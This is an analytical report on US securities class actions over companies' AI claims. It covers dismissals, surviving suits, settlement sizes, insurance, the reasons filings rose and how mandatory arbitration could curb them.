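The match is this close partly by luck, because investors did not file at a steady rate and real suits do not all take the median time. The model still shows that an 80% dismissal rate at this stage is no sign that AI suits are unusually weak, though it doesn't prove that half of them will succeed.

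A fairer method is to follow all the suits filed in a given period until they end. Even if all 16 dismissals came from the 30 suits filed before 2025, only 53% of those suits had failed so far. That share could still rise if more of them fail.

### Claims about AI that were too vague, or not false

#### TELUS International

TELUS International runs customer service for other companies and labels the data that developers use to train AI. Its investors challenged 33 statements from a period of about 18 months, in which its shares fell from $21.73 to $4.15. They relied on four former employees, who said among other things that:

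- the company had no AI technology of its own to sell, apart from data labelling;
- it had moved engineers with no AI training into "AI teams" to save money;
- its main generative AI product, Fuel iX, was ChatGPT behind a screen with the company's name on it.

On 11 August 2026, Victor Marrero, a federal judge in Manhattan, dismissed the suit. His *Decision and Order* (2026) rejects all 33 statements, some on more than one ground.

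| Ground | Example of a statement | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Puffery | The company had "meaningful capability at scale" | Too general for a reasonable investor to rely on |
| Opinion | It was "better positioned than most" to profit from AI | A subjective judgement, not a fact |
| Protected forecast | Demand would start to recover later in 2024 | A projection of future performance |
| Not false | Fuel iX was "backed by the power of generative AI" | The product did use generative AI |

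The last ground matters most for AI washing. TELUS had never told investors that it had built its own generative AI models, so evidence that it used OpenAI's did not contradict its statements. It had called its tools and platform "proprietary", which could be true of software built around another company's model. The investors had also conceded that data labelling and small pilot projects were AI products. Marrero considered having AI capabilities separate from earning revenue from them.

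Under this reasoning, a company with even modest AI products faces little risk from a suit over its "AI capabilities" in general. Phrases such as "at scale" and "full suite" are harder to challenge because they don't include a number, though investors could fairly object that they suggest more than pilot projects that customers did not want. Larkfield's claim that its AI handles most customer orders is easier to challenge, because someone can count the orders.

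The former employees were also poorly placed to support a claim about the whole company. One had worked for an affiliate and left before the class period began. The other three worked at WillowTree, a software business that TELUS had bought, and knew mainly about that division. A suit can therefore fail because nobody senior enough would talk to the investors' lawyers.

Marrero also found the evidence of scienter weak. The investors identified no report or internal figure that contradicted the executives' statements when they were made. TELUS had also been fairly open about its main problem. In July 2023, its chief executive told investors that price competition was getting worse and compared the choice between protecting revenue and profit margins to "Sophie's Choice".

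TELUS still faces proposed class actions in Canada after the dismissal. An Ontario judge has refused to pause one despite a similar case in British Columbia, according to Law Times' *Superior Court lets proposed Telus securities class actions proceed in parallel*.

#### UiPath

UiPath sells software that automates office tasks. In May 2024 it cut its revenue forecast for the year by about $150 million and announced that its chief executive was leaving. Investors accused it of hiding that changes to its contracts had been driving customers away.

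Judge John Cronan dismissed the suit in July 2025 but let the investors file a new complaint. They included accounts from four former employees, but Cronan dismissed that complaint too on 28 September 2026. Mondaq's *Southern District Of New York Dismisses Putative Securities Class Action* sets out the reasoning.

UiPath had warned that lost or delayed renewals could harm its results. The investors said the warning was misleading because customers were already leaving. Cronan disagreed, because the warning was generic and UiPath had never claimed to be keeping all its customers.

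Cronan found two other statements harder to decide. The finance chief had said UiPath was seeing results in "deal quality", and the chief executive had said "no doubt there's better execution". Both phrases are vague, but they describe the present and sound like reports of fact. Cronan did not have to decide the question because the claim failed on scienter.

The former employees said that executives could see customer losses in the company's sales systems. But the finance chief had told investors that the losses were concentrated among smaller customers, and the employees' most specific examples were of such customers. Cronan thought it more likely that the executives had miscalculated and carried out their strategy badly. A year earlier he had written that the law does not let investors "recast business setbacks as actionable fraud", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *UiPath Knocks Down Investor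 Suit Over Post-Turnaround Setback* (2025).

The UiPath suit was about contracts and renewals and had very little to do with AI, although UiPath sells AI software and the suit appears on lists of AI cases. The ruling is better evidence of how judges treat a failed sales strategy than of how they treat claims about what an AI system can do.

#### The other dismissals

Several more AI suits have failed at least once. The Legal 500 gives these outcomes:

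| Company | Outcome | Can the investors continue? |
|---|---|---|
| Tempus AI | Dismissed in November 2025 | No sign of a further complaint |
| GitLab | Final judgment for the company in January 2026 | Not in the trial court |
| iLearningEngines | Dismissed in March 2026 | Not in the trial court |
| C3.ai, older suit | Fraud claims dismissed in March 2026 | Yes, on one claim about its share offering |
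| C3.ai, newer suit | First complaint dismissed | Yes, the plaintiff refiled in August 2026 |
| Innodata | Dismissed in April 2026 | Yes, the judge allowed a new complaint |

In the Tempus case, the lead plaintiff admitted to lacking the information needed to meet the legal standard. GitLab's investors suffered one of the clearest defeats in their challenge to the company's claims about growth from AI.

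The Innodata suit is still worth watching because its investors make a much more specific accusation than most, that the company did no AI work of its own. A dismissal that allows a new complaint often means the judge wants more detail about who knew what and when.

The surviving claim in C3.ai's older case concerns the documents for the company's initial public offering, and the statute covering those documents does not normally require investors to prove intent. Nearly all the investors who filed AI suits in the first half of 2026 have no such claim to fall back on if their fraud claims fail.

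A dismissal also doesn't establish that a company told the truth. Federal prosecutors charged two iLearningEngines executives with fraud a month after the investors' suit failed. The charges are unproven, but prosecutors can obtain bank records and compel testimony before they bring a case, while investors have to write their complaint without either.

### Short sellers and outside experts

Investors who cannot find an inside witness often use a short seller's report instead. Judges tend to distrust these reports. *AI-Related Claims and Other Securities Litigation Trends to Watch* (Kasner, Musoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 Fourth Circuit decision about IonQ, a quantum-computing company. A short seller's report accused IonQ of running a "quantum Ponzi scheme", its shares fell, and investors sued.

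The suit failed on loss causation. The judges held that the report could not plausibly have revealed the truth to the market, because it relied on anonymous sources, carried disclaimers about its accuracy and disclosed the author's financial interest. The fall in the share price therefore did not show that a lie had cost investors money.

That could hurt the investors suing Oddity and Datavault, since both suits draw on short sellers' criticisms. Richtech's investors are in a better position, because they can rely on Microsoft's own statement.

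Plaintiffs without an insider may also try to rely on an outside expert. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit allowed a suit against the chipmaker Nvidia to proceed, based partly on an expert's later analysis of its revenues. The Supreme Court agreed to review that decision and then dropped the case without ruling. According to Kasner and colleagues, most trial judges have since refused to credit such opinions unless they rest on specific facts.

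This matters for AI washing because an engineer can sometimes test a product from the outside. If Oddity's matching system really is a simple questionnaire, an expert might be able to show it by entering different answers and recording the results. A judge could much more easily ignore an expert who only gives an opinion about what the company's AI probably could not do.

### Could the Gap ruling protect AI companies?

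In May 2026, the Second Circuit ruled for Gap, holding that a general warning about misjudging demand was not a promise that Gap had not already misjudged it. The TELUS and UiPath cases involved the same kind of risk warning.

AI companies can make the same argument. Most companies that sell AI products warn that customers may not adopt them, that competitors may do better or that costs may rise, all of which happen regularly in the industry. More than a quarter of the AI suits that CRA reviewed included complaints about inadequate warnings. These complaints are now harder to bring in New York, at least when the warning is a general one about an ordinary business risk.

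The ruling offers less protection for a warning about something specific. Suppose a company warns that its only data-centre builder "may" fall behind schedule, after the builder has told the company that the site is six months late. Delays are common in construction, but an investor could reasonably read the warning to mean that this builder was still on time.

Most AI suits are also outside the Second Circuit. The Ninth Circuit, which receives more of them, has been tougher on companies' risk warnings. In 2023 it revived a suit against Facebook, which had warned that outsiders could misuse its users' data. Investors alleged that Facebook knew at the time that this had already happened. The suits against Microsoft and ZoomInfo are in the Ninth Circuit, so Gap is unlikely to help either company much.

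### What survived

#### CVS

Investors' clearest recent win is against CVS, which they accuse of hiding that it used AI to deny patients care. On 27 August 2026, Manhattan judge Margaret Garnett dismissed part of the suit and let the rest proceed. Law360's *CVS Must Face Investor Claims Over AI Use Omissions* reports that the surviving claims concern "actionable half-truths" about the effects of doing so.

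CVS had told investors that its results came from causes such as "strong underlying performance". According to BFA (2026), which represents the investors, Garnett wrote that CVS had saved "a whopping $1.1 billion" by requiring approval before treatment and using AI to automate the reviews, while naming other factors as the main drivers of its success.

This claim was strong for two reasons. CVS had chosen to explain its profits, so leaving out a major cause could make the explanation misleading. If it had reported the profits without explaining them, the investors could have complained only about an omission. The missing cause also had a specific dollar figure, $1.1 billion, which is large enough to matter even at a company of CVS's size.

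UiPath's investors could not point to anything similar. UiPath had never said that few customers were leaving, and it had given investors some information about which customers were.

#### General Motors

General Motors investors challenged statements that cars from Cruise, the company's self-driving taxi business, were "safer than human drivers" and truly "driverless". Shah and colleagues report that the judge dismissed some claims as puffery but let the investors pursue a claim that Cruise had misrepresented how much human oversight its cars needed.

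The claim that the cars are "driverless" is easier to check than most statements about AI, because a company that employs people to watch over the cars and step in can count how often they intervene. The claim also describes the cars as they are now, so the protection for forecasts does not apply.

This is good news for investors with a case like Larkfield's or Opendoor's, in which people allegedly did the work credited to AI. But the CVS and General Motors rulings only allow the suits to continue, and neither judge has found that the company misled anyone.

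### After a suit survives

Investors can lose even after a judge lets their case proceed. UiPath faced another suit over its statements about competing with Microsoft, and Judge Denise Cote at first let it proceed. The two sides exchanged documents, and the investor, Paul Severt, filed a new complaint. In October 2025 Cote dismissed that complaint, holding that it did not adequately allege misleading statements or intent, according to Bloomberg Law's *UiPath Gets Investor Suit Dismissed After Exchange of Documents* (2025).

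The next obstacle is class certification. Boeing's investors failed at this stage in the Fourth Circuit because their expert had not committed to one way of calculating damages. Investors in AI suits may find it especially hard to commit to one method early.

First, bad news about AI often comes out together with other bad news. If the judge in the Microsoft case lets only the Copilot claim proceed, the investors' expert will need a way to separate the effect of Copilot's weak sales from that of slower cloud growth and higher spending. The ZoomInfo suit raises a similar problem.

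The second is that the value of an AI claim can change during the class period. A boast about AI might add $2 to a share price in one month and $10 a few months later, when investors are more excited about the technology. Early buyers would then have overpaid by much less than late buyers, and a single figure for the whole class would be wrong for most of its members.

An expert can overcome both problems by studying how the share price reacted to each piece of news, or by using analysts' reports to estimate what each was worth. But at least in the Fourth Circuit, the expert cannot safely leave the choice of method until later. None of the 15 AI suits from the first half of 2026 is in that circuit, so the judges hearing them don't have to follow the Boeing ruling. Defendants elsewhere will still cite it, and it may give them more leverage in settlement talks.

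### Apple, CoreWeave and Oracle

Courts have not yet ruled on whether the largest AI cases can proceed. In early November 2026, The Legal 500 described the suits against Apple, CoreWeave, Intuit and Oracle as still at an early stage.

The suit against Apple is the furthest along. On 25 February 2026, the company asked the judge to dismiss it, and both sides have finished their written arguments, according to *Apple Inc*, a page on the case by the law firm Kessler Topaz. Apple's main defence on Siri is a lack of scienter. It says there is no proof that, when it presented the new features in June 2024, it knew they would take longer than expected, according to CNA's *Apple seeks dismissal of fraud lawsuit over Siri AI, Epic injunction*.

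The investors' best reply is that Apple allegedly had no working prototype. If that is true, executives would have had good reason to doubt the schedule, though they may still have believed the engineers would meet it. The judge will have to weigh those two explanations under *Tellabs*.

The suit also accuses Apple of misleading investors about its compliance with a court order on App Store fees. The judge could dismiss the Siri claim and keep the App Store claim. Trackers would then show the case as an AI suit that had survived, although the remaining claim would have nothing to do with AI.

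Apple has already settled a separate case about the same features, brought by iPhone buyers. In July 2026 a judge approved the $250 million settlement, which gives buyers up to $95 per device (Miller, 2026, *Apple Siri settlement*). This does little to help the shareholders, because consumers can usually win a false-advertising case without proving that a company meant to deceive them, and a settlement is not a finding that it did.

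The suits against CoreWeave and Oracle will probably take longer. Investors sued both companies in early 2026, so at NERA's median pace a dismissal would come in the summer of 2027 and a settlement in late 2029. For Microsoft, those dates would be the end of 2027 and early 2030.

### Do AI suits fare better or worse than others?

The Legal 500 reports that some commentators believe AI suits settle more often and fail less often than other securities suits. Others say dismissals have become more common as judges have learned more about AI.

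Shah and colleagues conclude that AI suits are no more likely to survive than ordinary ones. They cite an analysis of nine rulings between 2023 and mid-2025. The judge dismissed at least part of the case in all nine.

The nine-out-of-nine figure counts every case in which the judge dismissed "at least part" of the complaint, a standard that is very easy to meet. A complaint may challenge dozens of statements, and a judge who rejects one claim and keeps the rest has dismissed part of the case. The CVS and General Motors rulings would both count, although the investors can continue both suits. It would be far more useful to know how many of the nine rulings left the investors with no claims.

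The result would not be very surprising for ordinary suits either. If judges dismissed at least part of the case in 80% of such rulings, they would do so nine times in a row by chance about 13% of the time.

NERA's larger tally includes only 20 finished suits, too few to establish that AI-related suits are dismissed more often than suits overall, even if timing were not a problem. The 95% confidence interval for their dismissal rate runs from about 56% to 94%, which just includes the 58% rate for all suits.

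Judges may have become stricter, but this is hard to test because law firms may also have filed weaker cases as AI became a more popular subject. Judges would dismiss more of those cases even if their standards hadn't changed. For now, the safest assumption is that AI suits fail about as often as other securities suits, since the legal tests are the same and the TELUS and UiPath rulings apply them in fairly conventional ways.

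### What the suits have paid

Most AI settlements so far have been small. Shah and colleagues found eight finalised by the end of January 2026, with a median of $4.075 million. NERA counts only four, probably in part because its tally leaves out suits from before 2022.

| Settlement | Amount |
|---|---:|
| TuSimple, which developed self-driving trucks | $189 million |
| Evolv, which makes AI weapons scanners | $15 million |
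| Aterian, which sells consumer products online | $1.3 million |
| Median of eight AI settlements | $4.1 million |
| Median of all settlements, 2017–2025 (Cornerstone) | $13 million |
| Median of all settlements, 2026 H1 (NERA) | $18 million |

The eight settlements averaged $33 million, much more than the median, because TuSimple's made up 72% of the total. The other seven averaged $10.7 million.

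Evolv's settlement is not among the eight listed because the company didn't ask a court to approve it until April 2026. Investors had accused Evolv of exaggerating how well its scanners detected weapons and of recording revenue improperly. Accounting errors leave written evidence, so the $15 million settlement may be a weaker guide to the value of an AI-washing claim than it seems.

The typical AI settlement was a little under a third of the $13 million median for 2017–2025 and less than a quarter of the $18 million median for the first half of 2026. The 2026 comparison is slightly unfair because the AI cases settled earlier, when settlements in general were smaller.

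At least four of the eight AI settlements were below $5 million, compared with 26% of all settlements between 2017 and 2025. This gap could be due to chance. If AI suits were no different from others, at least four of eight settlements would still be that small about 13% of the time.

The early settlements are a poor guide to what Microsoft, Oracle or Apple might pay. Settlement amounts depend mainly on how much investors could plausibly have lost, and the largest suits cover far more shares. Cornerstone also finds that settlements tend to be higher when the company has more assets and when an institution leads the case. Institutions lead all three suits, and South Korea's National Pension Service leads those against Apple and Microsoft.

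Settlements are nevertheless a small fraction of the losses that investors claim. In fraud cases that settled in the first half of 2026, the median settlement was 5.4% of plaintiff-style damages, Cornerstone's estimate of those losses. If Larkfield's investors had bought 40 million shares during the class period, still held them when the truth came out, and lost $15 on each because of the falsehood, their damages would be $600 million. A settlement at the median rate would be about $32 million. Larkfield's market value fell by $2.5 billion, almost 80 times the amount of that settlement.

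### Who pays

Insurers usually pay a large part of a settlement under the company's directors' and officers' policy. The policy typically covers executives' costs when the company cannot, reimburses the company when it does cover them, and covers the company itself in securities suits.

The company pays the first part of any claim, like the excess on a car insurance policy. The insurers then pay up to a limit. Legal fees normally count towards that limit, so a long defence leaves less for a settlement.

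Suppose Larkfield's policy pays up to $25 million after the company has paid the first $2 million, and Larkfield's lawyers cost $4 million. With the $32 million settlement, the total bill is $36 million, of which the insurers pay $25 million and Larkfield pays $11 million. If the court awards the investors' lawyers a quarter of the settlement, a fairly typical fee, the investors divide the remaining $24 million, or 60 cents for each share on which they lost $15.

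Executives rarely pay anything themselves. Insurance policies generally exclude deliberate fraud, but usually only after a court makes a final finding of it. A settlement avoids that finding and keeps the insurance money available, so both sides have a strong reason to settle before trial.

Larkfield's $11 million settlement comes out of the company's funds, so its current shareholders bear the cost. Some of them also receive part of the settlement, so they are partly paying themselves. Investors who sold their shares after the fall do better, because they collect from the settlement without contributing to it.

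If the company is bankrupt, its insurance may be almost the only money available to investors. iLearningEngines filed for bankruptcy more than a year before the judge dismissed its investors' suit, so even if they had won, they might have recovered little more than the insurance would cover.

Companies and their insurers also pay to defend suits that fail. It took UiPath's lawyers more than two years to defeat two versions of the complaint before Judge Cronan, and they also had to exchange documents in the case before Judge Cote.

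## Why did AI suits rise, and will the rise last?

The best-supported explanation for the rise in AI suits is that many more companies now talk to investors about AI, and investors' hopes for the technology make share prices more volatile. There is little evidence that companies lie more about AI than they did about earlier investment trends, or that private lawyers have taken over work that regulators dropped. The suits will probably continue while AI shares remain volatile. Earlier waves of suits suggest that a general fall in those shares would bring many more.

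### More companies talk about AI

Milev and Flores found in *AI and Securities Class Action Litigation* that about 76% of S&P 500 companies mentioned AI in their annual reports in 2025, up from 28% in 2021. *When AI Puffery Becomes Actionable Securities Fraud* (Polek, 2026) gives a higher figure, roughly 90% of large US companies by 2025, perhaps because it covers a different group of companies.

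Between 2021 and 2025, AI suits grew more slowly than talk about AI. If talk alone had caused the suits, the two should have grown at about the same rate.

| | 2021 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| S&P 500 annual reports that mention AI | 28% | 76% | 2.7 times |
| AI suits, Cornerstone's count | 8 | 16 | 2.0 times |
| AI suits, CRA's keyword search | 14 | 21 | 1.5 times |
| AI share of all suits, CRA's keyword search | 7% | 10% | 1.4 times |

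The number of suits per company that mentioned AI therefore fell, by about a quarter on Cornerstone's count and almost half on CRA's. The first half of 2026 may have reversed this decline. At that pace, Cornerstone would count 30 suits for the year, 3.75 times its 2021 figure. The share of companies mentioning AI cannot have grown more than 3.6 times over the same period, because it was already 28% in 2021. But CRA found seven suits in the first quarter, a pace that would only double its 2021 count.

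The timing fits the theory in 2024 but not in 2025. FactSet, a financial data company, found that 182 S&P 500 companies mentioned "AI" on their earnings calls for the second quarter of 2023, a record at the time. Half of the class periods in CRA's review lasted about a year or more, so complaints about what companies said in 2023 should have been filed mostly in 2024, when AI suits more than doubled. Companies mentioned AI more and more after that, but the number of suits hardly changed in 2025.

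The number of large companies that talk about AI on earnings calls may now be close to its ceiling. *Highest Number of S&P 500 Earnings Calls Citing “AI”* (Butters, 2026) reports that 337 calls mentioned AI in the latest season, or 68% of the total, only three more than in the season before. If so, further growth in suits would have to come mostly from bolder claims, bigger disappointments or smaller companies. Already, 30 of the 87 companies in CRA's review were worth less than $2 billion when the class period began, far too small for the S&P 500.

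Much of the new disclosure about AI is also of a kind that investors sue over less often. *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen, 2026) found that AI-related disclosures in S&P 500 annual reports rose by about 700% between fiscal years 2019 and 2024, and that by 2024 most of them appeared in the section on risks. In CRA's review, investors complained almost three times as often about exaggerated demand as about inadequate warnings.

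More talk about AI probably explains part of the rise, but some of those added cases are ordinary suits over weak sales that are now labeled as AI suits.

### Sharper falls in share prices

Cornerstone Research found that companies sued in the first half of 2026 had lost a median of 23% of their market value at the end of the class period, the highest median in 14 years. The median has risen every year since 2022, and larger falls give law firms more reason to sue.

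This median covers suits of every kind, so it cannot explain why AI suits increased. It also covers only companies that investors sued, so it would rise even in a calm market if law firms stopped suing over small share-price falls. The total number of suits stayed between 207 and 226 a year from 2022 to 2025, while the median was climbing.

Volatility is a more promising explanation, because a modest increase in it can make very large falls much more common. Suppose one-day moves in Larkfield's share price after quarterly results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8%. A fall of 20% or more would then follow about one report in 160. If excitement about AI raised the standard deviation to 12%, such a fall would follow about one report in 21, nearly eight times as often, even if Larkfield's executives were as honest as before. Real share prices make extreme moves more often than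 a bell curve predicts, so the true increase in such falls would be smaller, but it could still be large.

Investors can react strongly to AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Related Securities Suits Will Surge With Market Enthusiasm* reports that shares of Allbirds, a shoe company, rose more than 580% in a single day on its plan to become an AI infrastructure company called NewBird AI. Such a gain can disappear if the plan goes badly.

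Butters's figures offer broader but indirect evidence. From the end of 2025 to June 2026, shares in S&P 500 companies that mentioned AI on their latest calls rose 13.1% on average, but the median rise was only 5.5%. Among the other companies, the average was 7.7% and the median 6.2%. The wide gap between the average and the median in the AI group means that a few shares rose far more than the rest, and those shares could fall furthest.

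Healthcare supports the same argument. Biotechnology shares often rise or fall sharply on a single clinical trial result, and drug companies have long faced many securities suits. Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm, calculates that health companies faced 26% of federal securities class actions in the first half of 2026 and technology companies faced 28%.

Company size explains much less, because very large companies such as Microsoft are rare among the defendants. Only five of the 87 companies in CRA's review were worth more than $200 billion, and the median was worth $4.1 billion.

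None of this rules out an increase in misconduct, which nobody can measure directly. If executives were lying more often about AI, investors should find it easier to plead strong cases, and courts should dismiss fewer of them. So far AI suits seem to fail about as often as others, which favours volatility as the explanation, but this evidence is weak because most of the recent suits are still pending.

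### A few busy law firms

Four law firms brought 12 of the 15 AI suits in Cornerstone's count. Pomerantz and Glancy Prongay Wolke & Rotter filed four each, and The Rosen Law Firm and Levi & Korsinsky filed two each.

That does not look like specialisation when compared with the same firms' other work. Cornerstone also tracked suits over several newer subjects, some from late 2025.

| Subject | Suits | Brought by the four firms |
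|---|---:|---:|
| AI, 2026 H1 | 15 | 12 |
| US tariffs, since August 2025 | 6 | 6 |
| Private credit, since December 2025 | 4 | 4 |
| Pump-and-dump schemes, since November 2025 | 10 | 0 |

The tariff suits typically accuse a company of overstating how well it could cope with US trade policy. The private credit suits concern funds that lend to businesses. Pomerantz brought four of the six tariff suits, and Glancy brought all four private credit suits. Pomerantz also filed two of the three cryptocurrency suits in the first half of 2026.

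These firms appear to sue over whatever has just made share prices fall. The three firms behind the pump-and-dump suits look much more specialised. Cornerstone does not give the four firms' share of all filings, so we cannot tell whether their 80% share of the AI suits is unusual for them.

The business model of plaintiffs' law firms probably speeds up a wave of suits but does not start one. A firm that has drafted one complaint about data-centre spending can write the next more cheaply, because the arguments over Microsoft, Oracle and Rackspace are similar. But the firm still needs a large fall in the share price, and it often does not keep the case, as in the Microsoft suit.

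### Has the regulator stepped back?

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, can bring cases against companies that exaggerate their use of AI, a practice called AI-washing. According to The Legal 500, which cites Bloomberg Law, the SEC has stepped back from these cases under its chair, Paul Atkins, and private suits are increasingly taking their place.

The SEC's record gives the first half of that claim some support:

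- **2024:** The SEC brought its first AI-washing action, against two investment advisers.
- **Early 2025:** It brought cases against Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company, and the founder of Nate, a shopping app. Atkins took office in April, after both.
- **First half of 2026:** It brought no cases focused on AI claims.
- **August and September 2026:** It brought three.

Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026) describes the SEC's three latest AI-washing cases. GenesisAI, a start-up, allegedly invented a waiting list of customers for its AI model marketplace. It settled, and its former chief executive agreed to pay a $50,000 penalty and give up another $50,000. The other two cases concern alleged scams. One trading platform, Cryptoaiml, claimed its AI signals were 98% accurate, but according to the SEC it never made a trade. The other,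 TSAI Pro, rented out AI trading bots that allegedly did not exist.

The SEC became less active on AI but has not abandoned the subject. The claim that private suits are filling the gap fits the evidence poorly. AI suits more than doubled in 2024, just as the SEC was starting to bring these cases. In the second half of 2025, the first full half-year under Atkins, investors filed only four. CRA suggests that the SEC's first action in 2024 may instead have encouraged private suits by drawing lawyers' attention to AI claims.

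The two kinds of case also have mostly different targets. The SEC cases involve a start-up and two alleged scam platforms, whose victims could not easily bring the kind of suit that Cornerstone counts. Private lawyers look for large listed companies whose shares have just fallen, such as Microsoft or CoreWeave, whether or not the SEC is interested.

Private suits were also recovering far more money than the SEC before it changed course. Labaton's *SpaceX’s IPO Asks Investors to Surrender More Than They Realize* puts class action settlements in 2024 at $3.7 billion, compared with $345 million recovered through SEC enforcement. Labaton represents investors, including those suing Microsoft, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the gap is more than ten to one, and small disputes over the figures wouldn't change the conclusion.

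Reduced regulatory enforcement offers companies little protection from lawsuits. Alston & Bird (2026) warned companies in August not to treat it as "a proxy for reduced litigation risk".

### How earlier waves ended

Cornerstone's yearly counts cover the decline of three earlier waves.

| Suits filed | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 H1 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SPACs | 28 | 27 | 11 | 10 | 8 | 84 |
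| Cryptocurrency | 23 | 15 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 57 |
| COVID-19 | 20 | 11 | 15 | 3 | 0 | 49 |
| AI | 6 | 7 | 15 | 16 | 15 | 59 |

SPAC suits declined as investors ran out of new defendants. Hundreds of SPACs raised money in 2020 and 2021, and many of the businesses they bought soon missed their forecasts. The boom ended in 2022, but investors filed almost as many suits in 2023, because it took time for the businesses to fall short. Filings then fell by more than half in a year.

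Cryptocurrency suits were most common in 2022, the year crypto prices crashed and the exchange FTX collapsed. The number of suits fell by about a third the next year and by half the year after. The suits came with the crash because people who buy during a boom have no losses to sue over until prices fall.

COVID-19 suits ended because companies stopped making important claims about the pandemic and their old claims became too old to sue over. Under Section 10(b), investors must sue within two years of discovering the facts and within five years of the violation, so by the end of 2025 they could no longer sue over statements from 2020. The decline was uneven, with more suits in 2024 than in 2023, so a single flat year, like 2025 for AI suits, is weak evidence that a wave has peaked.

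The wave of AI suits should last longer than the other three. Only a limited number of companies are SPACs or crypto businesses, but any company can use AI, and more than half of the companies in CRA's review were outside the information technology sector. COVID-19 also affected nearly every company, but the emergency ended, while companies are still spending heavily on AI and making new promises about it. Investors could sue as late as 2031 over a promise made in late 2026.

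AI shares have also not had a crash like crypto's in 2022. Most AI suits so far have followed bad news at a single company. If many AI companies lost half their value in the same month, law firms would have dozens of possible defendants. Alexander Aganin of Cornerstone told CFO Dive that he expected AI suits to continue if AI companies' shares stay volatile, as some market observers predict.

Brian Cochran, a partner at Robbins Geller, which represents shareholders, thinks AI suits could dwarf the crypto and SPAC waves (Aquino, 2026, *More Securities Class Actions Are About AI. Is This Just Another Trend?*). Since 2022, investors have filed only two more AI suits than crypto suits. They filed 117 SPAC suits from 2021 to mid-2026, compared with 72 AI suits since 2020, so even at 30 a year, AI suits would not catch up before 2028. Cochran's prediction is plausible if AI shares crash, but it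 doesn't follow from the current numbers.

New share sales could also lead to more suits. CRA found Section 11 claims in 22 of the 87 AI suits it examined. Such claims appeared in eight of 13 AI suits in 2022 but only two of 21 in 2025. If many AI companies go public in the next few years and then disappoint investors, the proportion of AI suits with these claims could rise again, as it did when companies that listed in the 2021 boom lost value.

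The AI wave may end less clearly than earlier waves did. If AI becomes part of nearly every business, trackers will find an AI category as useless as a category for suits that involve the internet. They might then drop it even though investors are still suing over the same kinds of statements.

### Filings since June

Unlike in 2025, AI suits have not slumped in the second half of 2026. The D&O Diary had recorded 24 by the end of September, already 50% more than the 16 it counted in all of 2025.

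If its midyear count was between 15 and 18, like Cornerstone's and NERA's, then its count of 24 by the end of September means investors filed between six and nine AI suits in the third quarter. Even six would be more than Cornerstone counted in the second half of 2025. The total number of securities class actions seems to have held steady. The 24 AI suits were just under 14% of the year's filings, so investors must have filed roughly 175 suits of all kinds by the end of September. That leaves about 55 for the third quarter, compared with the 52 Cornerstone counted in the second.

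The new defendants include Rackspace, the cloud company that cut its forecasts as it moved into AI, and Wix.com, which makes website-building software. In August, The D&O Diary added these two suits to Cornerstone's 15, for a total of 17 for the year. Seven more in under two months would be unusually fast, so part of the jump to 24 probably comes from suits that the blog counts and Cornerstone does not, such as the one against Power Solutions.

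The suit filed against Intel on 13 November would bring the blog's total to at least 25 and make AI's share of losses large again. The trackers normally publish full-year figures in January, so there is no complete count yet for October to December. If the fourth quarter matches the third, the year will end with 30 to 33 AI suits, about twice as many as in 2025.

These totals exclude some new AI cases. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* describes a November suit over claims that Alphabet, Google's parent company, unlawfully trained AI on creative works, images and voiceprints. The suit is a derivative suit, which a shareholder brings on the company's behalf against its own directors. Any damages would go to Alphabet, not to investors who bought its shares at an inflated price, so the trackers do not count it as a securities class action.

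### Could arbitration stop the suits?

A change in SEC policy on mandatory arbitration clauses could eventually reduce the number of class actions, whatever happens to AI shares. These clauses require shareholders to take their claims to a private arbitrator instead of a court, usually one investor at a time.

The SEC had long discouraged such clauses through its control over new share offerings. A company cannot sell shares until the SEC declares its registration statement effective, and it normally asks the staff to do so on a particular date. Lawyers understood that the staff would refuse if the company's governing documents forced investors to arbitrate securities claims. On 17 September 2025, the commissioners voted 3–1 to end that practice, according to BCLP's *Divided SEC Clears Way for Mandatory Arbitration Clauses in Company Governance Documents* (2025).

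Cooley's *SEC Reverses Policy to Be Neutral on Mandatory Arbitration Bylaws* explains that the commissioners found mandatory arbitration clauses do not conflict with federal securities law, but took no view on whether arbitration is good for companies or investors. The SEC staff now checks whether a company has properly told investors about the clause.

#### SpaceX and the few other adopters

Only a few companies have adopted such clauses. Zion Oil & Gas, a small exploration company, was the first listed company to adopt one, within months of the vote. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, became the first major company with one when it went public in June 2026, in the largest initial public offering in history.

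Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX’s Novel Shareholder Dispute-Resolution Bylaws Could Have Far-Reaching Implications* explains that shareholders must first take most claims to the Texas Business Court, a state court. If that court makes a final ruling that it has no jurisdiction, the claim goes to arbitration in Houston. Shareholders must bring their claims individually in either place, although SpaceX keeps the right to combine them.

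Under SpaceX's bylaws, a Section 11 claim would stay in the Texas court because state courts can hear claims under the 1933 Act. A Rule 10b-5 claim would end up in arbitration because only federal courts can hear claims under the 1934 Act. If all 15 companies in Cornerstone's AI count had had the same bylaws, and courts had enforced them, none of the suits could have gone ahead as a class action.

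Without the class action, a small investor would usually have to give up the claim. Someone with 200 Larkfield shares lost $3,000 because of the falsehood, far less than a lawyer and an economist would charge to prove the claim. A pension fund with two million shares lost $30 million and could still afford to bring its own case.

#### The arguments

Supporters see arbitration as a matter of choice. CCMR, a research group on financial regulation, argues in its *Statement Re. Mandatory Individual Arbitration* (2025) that the Federal Arbitration Act protects the right of companies and shareholders to agree to arbitrate, and that securities law does not take that right away. Companies also want to avoid the cost of class actions, much of which falls on their current shareholders.

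Opponents doubt that shareholders really have a choice. Governance Intelligence's *Shareholder advocacy group challenges SpaceX governance* reports that the heads of three large public pension systems in New York and California objected to SpaceX's plans before it listed. They pointed out that if SpaceX joins the major share indexes, funds that track them will have to buy its shares whatever its bylaws contain. The objection is strong because millions of people own shares only through such funds and never see the prospectus.

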